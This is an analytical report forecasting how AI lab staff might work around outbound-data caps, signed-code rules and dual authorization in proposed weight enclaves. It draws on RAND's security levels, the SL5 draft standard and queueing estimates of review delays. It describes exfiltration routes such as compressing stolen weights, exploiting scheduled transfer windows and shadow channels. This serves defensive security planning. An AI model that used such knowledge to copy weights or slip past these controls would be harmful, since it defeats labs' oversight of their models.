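# Forecasting how AI researchers will work around strict transfer rules for model weights

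## What a weight enclave is and what its transfer rules forbid

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware without the developer's safeguards and monitoring. A weight enclave is an isolated computing environment that holds the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Security specialists have proposed such enclaves, with strict limits on the data that may leave, to keep foreign states from stealing the most capable models. These limits also apply to the researchers who build and study the models, whose work depends on moving data out of the same machines. Researchers can comply and wait, ask for an exception, or find ways around the rules. Whether an enclave stays closed in practice depends on which of these they choose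 and how often.

RAND, a US research organisation, focused its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* on weights because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. The report cites Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* for training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and a description of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, carry the same risk. They often include the extra data needed to resume training, and a single run can leave many of them behind.

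### Why size helps the defender

Egress is data leaving a protected environment. An outbound cap limits how much data can leave the enclave in a given time, preferably through hardware. It works because weights are much larger than most of what people need from a model. RAND said in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow, while a text answer takes up a few kilobytes.

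One of RAND's illustrations is a server that accepts code and data freely but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave, compared with a little over two hours on an ordinary gigabit office line. The cap holds even if an attacker has stolen every password, provided nobody can change it through software.

A thief may not need the full terabyte, however, so the theft could take far less than 285 years. Models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which would shrink a file that stores 16 bits per weight to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that a portion of the weights, perhaps 25 percent, might be enough to confer dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. A tenfold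 reduction cuts the terabyte to 100 gigabytes and the 285 years to about 28.

The number of people who share the allowance matters even more. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each receive one gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers used their full quotas, the total would be 600 gigabytes a year. RAND's example of a sensible total is under 1 percent of the weights' size per year, and 1 percent of a one-terabyte model is 10 gigabytes. Both figures are illustrations, but the first is 60 times the second, and a lab could cite either as a RAND-style cap.

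A cap also doesn't protect small secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. RAND concedes that the approach might stop working if capable models became much smaller.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not hamper legitimate work much. Others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that work. The second group's objection gives rise to the forecasting problem, because if they are right about the harm, the people affected will look for ways to avoid it.

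### Security levels and controlled crossings

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker they should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND first includes hardware limits on output at SL4 and a completely isolated network at SL5. In 2024, it judged SL5 unattainable.

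An enclave is far from ordinary practice. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs' security staff to make SL5, the highest security level, attainable. In her conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with some perhaps beginning on SL4. This was her own impression, since labs do not publish such ratings. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which a lab setting up an enclave would have to remove.

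Isolated networks still need to exchange some data with other networks. Governments with classified systems have long handled this through cross-domain solutions, which are devices or procedures that check data and pass it between networks of different security levels. One kind is a one-way link, hardware that carries data in only one direction. It is very secure but rather awkward to use, because a researcher who sends a program inward through the link gets nothing back, not even an error message. Another kind is a guard, which checks each item against a set of rules before letting it through.

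A person has to review any case that software cannot decide. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on the control catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, which allows human review in place of automated filtering or alongside it. NIST also cautions that the more advanced filtering these crossings need is generally not sold as a standard product, so a lab that wants a fast and trustworthy crossing may have to build one.

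### The rules of the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. This preliminary draft has no legal force and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

Staff develop, train and internally use the protected models in an outer zone called the SL5 Network. Weight enclaves are zones inside that network. They hold the weights of the models that a lab has designated for this protection, along with the systems that must access those weights directly: training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), inference (running the model to get output) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model).

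- The wider SL5 Network is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites, including city offices, over encrypted links. Outside data goes first to a physically separate staging area for screening.
- Each enclave stays within a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.
- Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave into the wider network. Monitoring and bandwidth accounting supplement the cap, but the cap is there to hold when they fail.
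- Transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, with physical safeguards along the way.
- Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. Everything else is off by default, and the AI chips themselves check the signature.
- Interactive coding inside an enclave is forbidden. Nobody may sit at a prompt next to the weights, try a line, see what happens and try another.
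- Weight operations need dual authorization, a rule that two authorized people must approve an action. At least one of them must be a custodian from the highest of five staff clearance tiers.
- Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are banned from the secure zones, which the draft names Red Zones.

The last rule's ban also covers the desks of people who never enter an enclave, because any machine with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone. They could not take a video call at the computer they use for research. Only staff in the top clearance tier may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

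The coding rules are probably the largest departure from how machine-learning research is normally done. Thiergart and colleagues soften them by letting researchers and AI models on the wider network write and run experimental code that has not passed full human review, as long as it stays inside confined environments. They can also send requests to a protected model from outside its enclave and receive the output, subject to the cap, but they cannot run unreviewed code on the weights themselves. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give full access to the weights and would fail even its SL3 recommendations.

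Relying on physical media also makes it difficult to spread a training run over several data centres, which normally exchange large amounts of data over fast networks. The draft says such runs may be infeasible under its rules. Its one speculative suggestion is a form of distributed training in which the sites synchronise once a day by carrying updates between them on encrypted drives.

Inbound data also has to wait. Thiergart and colleagues worry about poisoned training data and text crafted to subvert a model, so all outside material stays in staging until automated screening clears it. The draft is a little inconsistent about human review. Its overview describes data going through both automated detection and human review, but the detailed control sends a person only the items that software has flagged or could not judge, and lets the lab review a sample of those. The expected delay depends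 on which version applies, since reviewing everything would take longer. The human review in these controls applies to inbound data, while the main barrier for data leaving an enclave is the cap.

Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number for the cap. They ask labs to set it so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long, given the model's size and the expected attacker, and they list the specific thresholds among their open questions. They also leave open whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building. The missing number is the most important gap for a forecaster. Most researchers might not notice a generous cap for weeks, but they would hit a tight one daily, because even individual research transfers can be large. A prediction about the SL5 rules therefore has to state which cap it assumes.

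### What labs have disclosed

Anthropic has described the closest thing to an outbound cap in commercial use. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) reports "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls on the secure environments that hold the company's model weights. Many of Anthropic's more than 100 security controls follow established practice elsewhere, but in a shorter announcement the company singled out egress bandwidth control as the one more specific to protecting weights.

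Anthropic expected that the limits would in time be low enough to stop a theft, but did not claim that they already were. It also expected to catch unusual outbound traffic and block it. The early benefit was that setting limits forced the company to find out how data was flowing out of its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic added that air-gapped networks might eventually become necessary and that the controls were a step towards them.

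The same document describes a working form of dual authorization. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Anthropic's standard differed from a small-scale SL5 in two ways. It left nation-state attackers out of scope, along with "sophisticated" insiders, a category that included anyone who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. The company also listed resolving and reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps. It gave no count, and some exceptions are normal when an organisation introduces new controls on systems already in use. Still, these exceptions existed while the limits were preliminary and presumably looser than they would become.

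The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. The news report *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, July 2025) relays a *Financial Times* story based on unnamed people close to the company. They said OpenAI had adopted a deny-by-default policy, under which internal systems can't connect to the internet without permission. They also said it had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and divided projects into "tents", compartments whose code and data only approved team members could see.

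Compartments slowed development and made it harder for teams to collaborate. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, adding that over time more people were getting access to what they needed. If that account is accurate, OpenAI eased the problem by giving more people authorised access. But it is one anonymous recollection, about secrecy between teams rather than a cap on data, and we can't expect it to show whether anyone also found unofficial workarounds.

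Both accounts date from mid-2025, and lab policies have changed since. Neither describes a full weight enclave, so statements about how researchers would behave in one are forecasts.

### Workarounds, exceptions, shadow channels and theft

A workaround is any way of getting work done that departs from the rule as written, for reasons other than theft or sabotage. Discussions of insider risk tend to group all three together, though they call for quite different responses. Suppose two engineers who may approve weight operations routinely approve each other's requests without reading them. The work goes faster and nobody has taken anything, but dual authorization still adds a delay without providing a second person's review.

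An exception is a workaround that someone with authority has approved. For example, a head of security might let a team exceed the outbound cap for one week to move a large set of results. An exception with no end date is a standing exception, and after a year or two newcomers may mistake it for the rule.

A shadow channel is a route for data that staff use without approval. A researcher creates one if she keeps experiment logs on an unregistered drive because the approved transfer takes days. She may believe she is helping her employer.

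A thief, by contrast, wants the material for himself or for someone else. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Documents like those are tiny next to a model's weights, so an outbound cap sized to protect weights would hardly have slowed him.

Why staff break a transfer rule matters for management and fairness, but it matters less for security. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes exploiting additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and one such copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence. An intruder who finds a route that staff opened for convenience can use it as easily as they do. A forecast therefore has to count well-meant breaches as well as malicious ones.

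The number of workarounds to expect depends on workaround pressure, which is the strength of the incentive to seek an exception or a shadow channel, given the delay, the value of the work and the perceived risk. A two-hour wait for a routine chart creates little pressure, but a two-week wait during a failing training run creates a lot, particularly if colleagues have broken the rule before without consequences. Because there is no full enclave to observe, forecasters have to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that provides a starting rate. The closest candidates are military networks and closed research sites, where people have worked under comparable rules for decades.

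## Listing the research work that must cross the boundary

Before comparing an AI lab with a military network, a forecaster needs to know which research tasks an enclave would hinder, because tasks differ widely in how much data they move out of it. A model reads and writes text in tokens, short chunks that are often part of a word. Reading a model's answer takes about four bytes out of the enclave per token, but copying everything the model computed while producing that token may take out 800,000 times as much.

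Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides AI research into six phases that are a good starting point for this list: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to sort the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with some independence. Deciding and designing mostly produce documents, and people can do both without touching the weights. Most of the trouble with the transfer rules will come in building, running and analysing.

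For each job, the inventory should record what moves, how big it is, which way it goes, how often, which rule applies, and whether the work could stay inside the enclave. Direction matters because the SL5 draft applies the outbound cap to data leaving an enclave, requires testing and a signature for code going in, and requires screening for material from outside the company. There are also two boundaries, one around each enclave and another around the wider SL5 Network. One boundary separates a researcher in a city office on that network from the enclave, and both separate an outside tester from it.

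The entry on staying inside is the easiest to get wrong. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems with heavy data needs inside the enclave, so that their data isn't subject to the cap. This solves the bandwidth problem, but the enclave's code rules still apply, so a job that moves inside will wait for code approval instead of data. Marking such a job as solved in the inventory will understate the conflict.

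A little evidence suggests that when access to a protected model gets harder, some of the demand for it will shift to other models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security research environments after preliminary signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the computing, and staff anecdotes support that interpretation. One week of data from one company isn't enough to show whether the substitute work was as valuable.

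A lab can measure the sizes of its own transfers, as Anthropic began to do when it set its first egress limits, but an outsider has to assume most of those sizes.

### A worked example of the cap

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real lab. The daily cap follows from one line of arithmetic:

daily cap = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × days the theft should take)

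A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Ignoring compression for now, if the lab wants copying the model to take a year, it must cap transfers at about 5.5 gigabytes a day, or 63 kilobytes a second.

Text fits easily within the cap. At 4 bytes a token, about 1.4 billion tokens can cross each day, enough to send each of 10,000 employees a long book. Even 4 bytes is a generous estimate. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) count about 17 bits a token, or just over 2 bytes, because a sender can transmit each token's number in the model's vocabulary instead of its letters.

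Resumable checkpoints are far too large to transfer under the cap. With a common training method, a checkpoint stores each weight, a more precise copy of it, and two running averages, which together take roughly 14 bytes per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model, that is about 14 terabytes, which would take seven years to transfer.

### Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a token. We assume a model with 100 layers and 2 bytes per value. We give it 16,384 values per layer, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses for its bandwidth calculations.

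A full record of one token then takes 3.3 megabytes, so about 1,700 tokens, or two to three pages of text, use up the day's allowance. A more serious dataset of a million tokens would produce 3.3 terabytes, which is larger than the weights and would take about 600 days to transfer out. Saving only one of the 100 layers raises the daily total to about 167,000 tokens, which is workable for some projects if the researcher already knows which layer to look at.

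Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap assumes models are much larger than the outputs people need, and that a lab must find other controls where this assumption fails. The assumption fails here, but they avoid the problem by placing interpretability inside the enclave. That probably works for large, settled analyses, since only the results have to leave.

Much interpretability research is exploratory, though. A researcher finds an odd pattern, checks whether it appears on other inputs, changes one thing and looks again. Each step could take a few lines of new code that needs testing and a signature, and the ban on interactive coding removes the usual way of doing these steps quickly. Researchers must therefore either move the data out under the cap or analyze it inside under the code rules. I expect interpretability to conflict with the rules more severely than any other kind of work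 on the list.

### Debugging

Debugging involves transfers of very different sizes. If a training run records 1,000 measurements of 4 bytes each at every step, and a step takes 6.2 seconds as in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, the measurements total about 56 megabytes a day, or 1 percent of the cap. Text logs could be much larger. If 16,000 chips each generated a megabyte of log messages a day (an assumption), each day's logs would total 16 gigabytes, about three days' allowance. A lab could keep most of the logs inside and send out only the errors, but this filter might drop messages needed to explain a failure.

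Memory dumps, which are copies of everything in a machine's memory at the moment it failed, are the hardest to accommodate. One version of Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a dump from a single chip would take about 15 days to transfer under the cap, and a dump from a group of 128 would take five years. The memory of a chip that is running the model also contains part of the weights, so a security team would have good reason to refuse the transfer even if it fit under the cap.

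An interactive session, by contrast, transfers little data. An engineer who pauses a failing program and inspects its state might send and receive a few kilobytes, so the cap wouldn't stop her, but the ban on interactive coding would. Instead, she can write a diagnostic program, submit it for testing and signing, read its output and then write the next one.

Agents already do much of the work, but they won't remove this conflict. OpenAI says that technical help and run monitoring were among the uses of agents that grew most between January and August 2026. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Under the SL5 draft, an agent needs the same signature as a human to run a new diagnostic next to the weights, and it will request that signature sooner and more often than a human would.

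### Changing code quickly

A code change may be only a few kilobytes, and there is no cap on inward transfers. However, code changes are subject to the testing and signing rule, which is difficult to follow because there are so many of them.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. To reach this conclusion, he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him.

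Every line of code that runs next to the weights in an enclave needs approval, so the amount of code matters more than how much research it represents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A strict signing rule would add work at that step.

The most important unknown is how much of this code has to run inside an enclave. A new training method for the protected model has to, and so does a faster way of running it. Website changes, experiments on small unprotected models, and code that only sends requests to a protected model can stay outside. If 2 percent of the code has to run inside, most researchers will rarely notice the rule, but at 30 percent they will notice it every day. A lab could measure this share by labelling a month of code changes, which is one of the easiest useful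 measurements to take before building anything.

### Evaluation and outside testers

Employees who test a model by asking it questions should have little trouble staying under the daily cap. Ten thousand questions with answers of 2,000 tokens each produce 80 megabytes, or 1.5 percent of the cap. But a thousand long agent runs, at a million tokens each, would send 4 gigabytes, nearly three quarters of the cap. The lab could score the runs inside the boundary and send out only the results, but evaluators often want to read what the model did, particularly when a score looks wrong.

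Testers from outside the company have much more difficulty, mostly for reasons unrelated to the cap. The air gap keeps them from logging in from their own offices. If they come in person, they need an escort, and the facility logs everything they do. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to imitate or reverse-engineer the model. Any transcripts a tester wants to take home are therefore protected material.

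Safety testers' questions may also be held up on the way in. The screening covers evaluation data and prompts, and it looks for adversarial content, including jailbreak attempts (inputs written to make a model ignore its safeguards). A good safety tester will bring such inputs. If the software works, it should quarantine them until a human reviewer decides whether to release them into the network. The draft permits their release, but because the filter treats them as attacks, a lab would need a separate procedure for safety testers from the start.

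### Moving checkpoints and training across sites

Most checkpoint sharing doesn't need to cross the boundary. If the team that trains a model and the team that fine-tunes it use machines in the same enclave, they can pass checkpoints freely. If the second team's machines are in another building, the checkpoint has to go on encrypted physical media, because it is thousands of times larger than the daily cap. This is slow, but the rules allow it, and a lab may need to do it only a few times a month.

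Scher and Thiergart ran into the same difficulty while working on treaty verification. They suggest limiting the links between groups of chips to one megabit a second in each direction, about twice the example cap. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at that speed would take around 75 days, so they propose periodically opening the link at full speed, for example once every 48 hours. The SL5 cap covers only outbound data, so it would not slow down loading a model. A lab that wanted fast copying between sites might still be tempted to schedule a similar window for outbound data. In an enclave, that would be a standing exception to the cap that a thief who knew the schedule could use.

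Training one model at several sites produces the largest transfers. In the common arrangement that Scher and Thiergart analyse, each group of chips works through its own share of the data. The groups then exchange gradients, the corrections that training computes for every weight, and average them. For Llama 3.1 405B, each group of 128 chips would send and receive 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second each way. That is 1.5 million times the rate of about 85 kilobytes a second that the same chips need to take in text when people are using the model. Their treaty proposal relies on this difference, since chips on a slow link can still answer questions but are nearly useless for a large joint training run. A lab that adopts the SL5 rules imposes much the same restriction on itself.

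Newer training methods narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart suppose sites could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would cut the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes a second. They describe this as a rough adjustment and a large source of error. The clearest results on less frequent exchange come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the compression result comes from fine-tuning. Even if both savings held at full scale, the remaining traffic would be about 200 times the example cap.

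Giving each site different layers of the model doesn't make the plan workable, because the sites then have to pass activations for every token. A one-megabit link carries activations for 12.5 tokens a second in Scher and Thiergart's example, while the Llama training run processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

### Why even text may not fit

Text has looked easy to handle so far, but that assumes a thief has to move all 2 terabytes of weights and that the readers are human.

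Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that an attacker could shrink weights 16-fold with little loss of performance, and claim that up to 100-fold is possible. They measured the 16-fold result on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a six-hundredth of the size of the example model, and its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by 1.6 percent. They extrapolate to larger models from how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, without showing that a large model still works well after compression. But RAND advised defenders in 2024 to assume a tenfold reduction, so 16-fold is a plausible planning figure.

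For the theft to still take a year, the cap has to shrink by the same factor as the weights. The table shows what is left for legitimate work. All its figures are illustrative, and each row assumes one kind of work uses the whole allowance.

| Compression available to a thief | Daily cap | Text tokens a day | Agents sending 1 million tokens a day | Tokens with full activations | Time to send one 80 GB memory dump |
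|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 GB | 1.4 billion | 1,400 | 1,700 | 15 days |
| 16-fold | 340 MB | 86 million | 86 | 100 | 8 months |
| 100-fold | 55 MB | 14 million | 14 | 17 | 4 years |

The last row also matches RAND's example of letting out no more than 1 percent of the weights' size in a year, so a lab could arrive at 55 megabytes a day without accepting the 100-fold claim.

The allowance in the middle row would be enough for human readers but not for agents. A thousand researchers would have 86,000 tokens each, more than most people can read in a day. But OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI inference a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

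Suppose a lab runs 30,000 agents and each sends a million tokens a day out of the enclave. Together they would send 120 gigabytes a day, which is 22 times the one-year cap that assumes no compression and about 350 times the cap that assumes 16-fold compression of the weights. The whole model compressed 16-fold is 125 gigabytes, so a cap high enough for this traffic would let a thief who used the full allowance take a compressed copy in about a day.

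The spending figures offer a rough check on whether such volumes are plausible. If a tenth of the median researcher's $600 a day pays for text that agents write, at an assumed $30 per million tokens, those agents write 2 million tokens a day. A thousand such researchers would generate 8 gigabytes a day, which exceeds the loosest cap in the table. The real total would be higher because the heaviest users spend more than the median.

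Not all of that text has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues note that a lab can strip out a model's reasoning before sending the answer. If this removed nine tenths of the 120 gigabytes, 12 would remain. The text can also be compressed. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the best lossless methods, which use a language model to predict the text, shrink it to about a tenth of its original size. These methods need the model to produce identical results on both sides of the boundary, which current hardware doesn't guarantee. Applying both measures would leave 1.2 gigabytes a day. That is well under the one-year cap that assumes the weights can't be compressed, but three and a half times the cap that assumes 16-fold compression.

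People working on upload limits saw a version of this problem early, with customers in place of agents. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the case for such limits in 2024. In the discussion below it on the forum LessWrong, a commenter thought it reasonably likely that a lab's most capable model sends out about as much data in normal commercial use as its weights contain, and called this comparable scale a core assumption of the method. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, identifies customer demand as the main difficulty, because a lab can't cap output below what it has to deliver to customers.

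That floor doesn't apply to an SL5 enclave on account of outside customers, since the network around it serves none, but internal agents create the floor again. Thiergart and colleagues give a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, and they expect protected models to write experiments that then run outside the enclave. The rules are therefore meant for the kind of lab whose text is least likely to fit under the cap.

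Images and video are harder to fit under the caps. At an assumed megabyte per image, the loosest cap allows about 5,500 images a day and the middle one about 340. Scher and Thiergart say they are unsure how to handle images and video under their own limits. They suggest, among other options, restricting most groups of chips to text and supervising the rest more closely.

### Ranking the conflicts

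The ranking below is a judgement, and it gives more weight to how often people would have no acceptable way to move a file than to the file's size. Training across sites therefore ranks sixth, although its transfers are by far the largest. A lab can settle the matter once by training in one place, and few employees would face it day to day. If frontier training runs are expected to outgrow single sites, training across sites would rank first. Agent output would rank low under a loose cap with few agents, but first under a tight cap with many. The cap used for comparing sizes, 5.5 gigabytes a day, is illustrative, and the frequencies are assumptions.

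| Rank | Work | What moves, and which way | Size | How often | Rule it meets | Could it stay inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploratory interpretability | Activations out, new code in | 3.3 MB a token; a day's cap covers 1,700 tokens | Many times a day | Outbound cap, signed code, ban on interactive coding | The data can, but the usual way of working can't |
| 2 | Debugging a failed run | Logs and memory dumps out, diagnostic code in | Measurements 1% of the cap; one chip's dump 15 days | Daily during a run | Ban on interactive coding, signed code, outbound cap | Partly, through signed diagnostic tools |
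| 3 | Fast changes to code that touches the weights | Code in | Kilobytes | Many times a day | Testing and signing | It has to run inside, so each change needs approval |
| 4 | Output from research agents | Text and code out | 120 GB a day for 30,000 agents, 22 times the cap | Continuous | Outbound cap | Reasoning can; instructions for outside experiments can't |
| 5 | Evaluation by outside testers | Test questions in, transcripts out | Megabytes to a few gigabytes | Before major releases | No external connections, screening, escorts | Yes, if testers come in person and leave the transcripts |
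| 6 | Training across sites | Gradients both ways | About 200 times the cap even after large savings | Continuous during a run | Outbound cap, no links between enclaves | Yes, if one site is big enough |
| 7 | Sharing checkpoints between sites | Weights and training data out | 1 year for weights, 7 years for a resumable checkpoint | A few times a month | Outbound cap, encrypted physical media | Yes, if both teams use the same enclave |
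| 8 | Evaluation by employees | Questions in, answers out | 80 MB for 10,000 answers, 1.5% of the cap | Daily | Outbound cap | Scoring can; reading transcripts usually can't |

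## Estimating the delay and the pressure it creates

Some of the delays in the inventory can be calculated directly. A researcher who wants an 80-gigabyte memory dump under the example cap will wait 15 days. Approval delays are harder to predict. When an engineer submits a diagnostic program for signing, or a filter quarantines a tester's prompts, the delay depends mostly on how many other people need a reviewer that day. A few extra requests can lengthen the wait from minutes to hours, and a forecaster who assumes that waits grow in proportion to the workload will miss this.

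### How a review queue behaves

The wait depends on how many requests arrive per hour (λ), how many one reviewer can finish per hour (μ) and how many reviewers there are (k). Utilization is the share of reviewers' time that the work takes up, or λ ÷ (kμ). At 100 percent or more, the backlog grows without limit. People wait even at lower levels because requests arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Reviewers can't use idle time from the morning to handle a rush in the afternoon.

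The standard model of one queue with several reviewers uses the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability C that a new request finds every reviewer busy. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) derives it along with the mean wait. If a = λ ÷ μ, which is the average number of reviewers at work, then:

B = (aᵏ ÷ k!) × k ÷ (k − a)

C = B ÷ (1 + a + a²÷2! + … + aᵏ⁻¹÷(k−1)! + B)

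mean wait = C ÷ (kμ − λ)

The mean wait is the chance of finding everyone busy divided by the spare capacity. If growing demand halves the spare capacity, the mean wait more than doubles.

Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout, that four reviewers take 20 minutes per request on average. Each finishes three an hour, so they can clear 96 in an eight-hour day. If 90 requests arrive that day, λ is 11.25 an hour, a is 3.75 and C is 0.865. The spare capacity is 0.75 requests an hour, so the mean wait before review starts is 0.865 ÷ 0.75 = 1.15 hours, or 69 minutes. With four more requests a day, the mean wait rises to 3.8 hours.

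Many people wait much longer than the mean. The share of requests that wait longer than w hours is C × e^(−(kμ − λ)w). *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives this formula for wireless networks in an appendix. The table shows the results of both formulas for several versions of the example.

| Requests a day | Reviewers and time per request | Daily capacity | Mean wait | Share waiting over 2 hours |
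|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4, at 20 minutes | 96 | Under 2 minutes | Almost none |
| 80 | 4, at 20 minutes | 96 | 20 minutes | 1% |
| 90 | 4, at 20 minutes | 96 | 69 minutes | 19% |
| 94 | 4, at 20 minutes | 96 | 3.8 hours | 58% |
| 90 | 4, at 21 minutes | 91 | 5.4 hours | 68% |
| 90 | 2 separate teams of 2, at 20 minutes | 48 per team | 2.4 hours | 43% |
| 90 | 5, at 20 minutes | 120 | 7 minutes | Almost none |
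| 90 | 4, with two spending 20 minutes each on every request | 48 | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

The last row shows the effect of dual authorization if both reviewers do the work properly. Every request then uses 40 minutes of staff time, and the backlog grows by 42 requests a day. After two working weeks it reaches 420 requests, or nearly nine days' work. The lab would need eight reviewers, working as four pairs, to get back to the 69-minute wait.

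Splitting the reviewers into teams also lengthens the wait more than a lab might expect. If a lab gave two enclaves half the reviewers each, for example because staff cleared for one project may not see the other, the mean wait would double to 2.4 hours, even though the total work and total staff stayed the same. The textbook has an exercise asking students to criticize the same mistake by hospital managers, who assume that half the patients need half the beds.

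The row with 21-minute reviews is probably the most worrying for a manager, since nobody would notice a one-minute change. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models how doctors change the way they work because of their legal liability. Near full capacity, small changes in their speed produce disproportionately large changes in patients' waits, and waits rise steeply whether the service has 6, 10 or 15 staff. Security reviewers who expect to take the blame for a leak may slow down too. In the example, they could also cut the mean wait from 69 minutes to about 20 by spending two minutes less on each request. They therefore have a strong reason to skim when colleagues complain, so the delay puts pressure on reviewers as well as on those asking for approval.

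Reviewers' spare capacity can disappear quickly in an AI lab. Four reviewers look overstaffed at 48 requests a day, but they have no spare time if coding agents double that number. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold within a few years, so a lab that sizes its review team from last year's requests is likely to have too few reviewers.

### Where the model departs from a real lab

In the model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Any free reviewer can take any request, nobody gives up waiting, and each day starts with the previous day's backlog. All waits are in working hours.

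Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the mean wait at 90 requests would be roughly half as long, about 35 minutes. The formula also gives a long-run average, and a queue at 98 percent utilization can take months to reach it. Waits at a new review desk may therefore seem manageable for weeks before they grow long.

Reviewers will also send some requests back for correction, which lengthens the delay because the corrected versions join the queue again. If one review in ten ends this way, 90 new requests a day lead to 100 reviews a day, which is more than four reviewers can handle.

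Deadlines cause the most delay because they bunch requests together. Suppose 130 requests arrive on the day before a release freeze. The reviewers clear 96 and leave 34 for the morning, so the first person to submit a request the next day waits almost three hours. After that, the usual 90 requests a day leave the reviewers time for only six from the backlog. Clearing it takes nearly six working days, so a lab with a deadline like this every week would never catch up.

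There is some evidence that people bunch their work near deadlines. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied employees who had to send an AI assistant 200 queries a month, and found that many rushed to meet the target near the deadline. About a third of the counted interactions looked unlikely to be real work. These employees were meeting an imposed quota, so the study is only a loose guide to how researchers who need an approval would behave. Closer to research, *A Green(er) World for A.I* (2023) plotted the power use of a computing cluster at MIT against the number of AI conference deadlines each month, but its authors say their preliminary analysis doesn't establish a connection.

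Requests also bunch up when a training run fails, even if no deadline is near. One fault can lead a dozen engineers to submit diagnostic programs within the same hour, so the queue tends to be longest when delays do the most harm.

### When a workaround becomes attractive

A simple rule converts the delay into workaround pressure. A workaround becomes attractive when:

expected delay × cost per hour of delay > effort of the workaround + perceived chance of getting caught × perceived cost of getting caught

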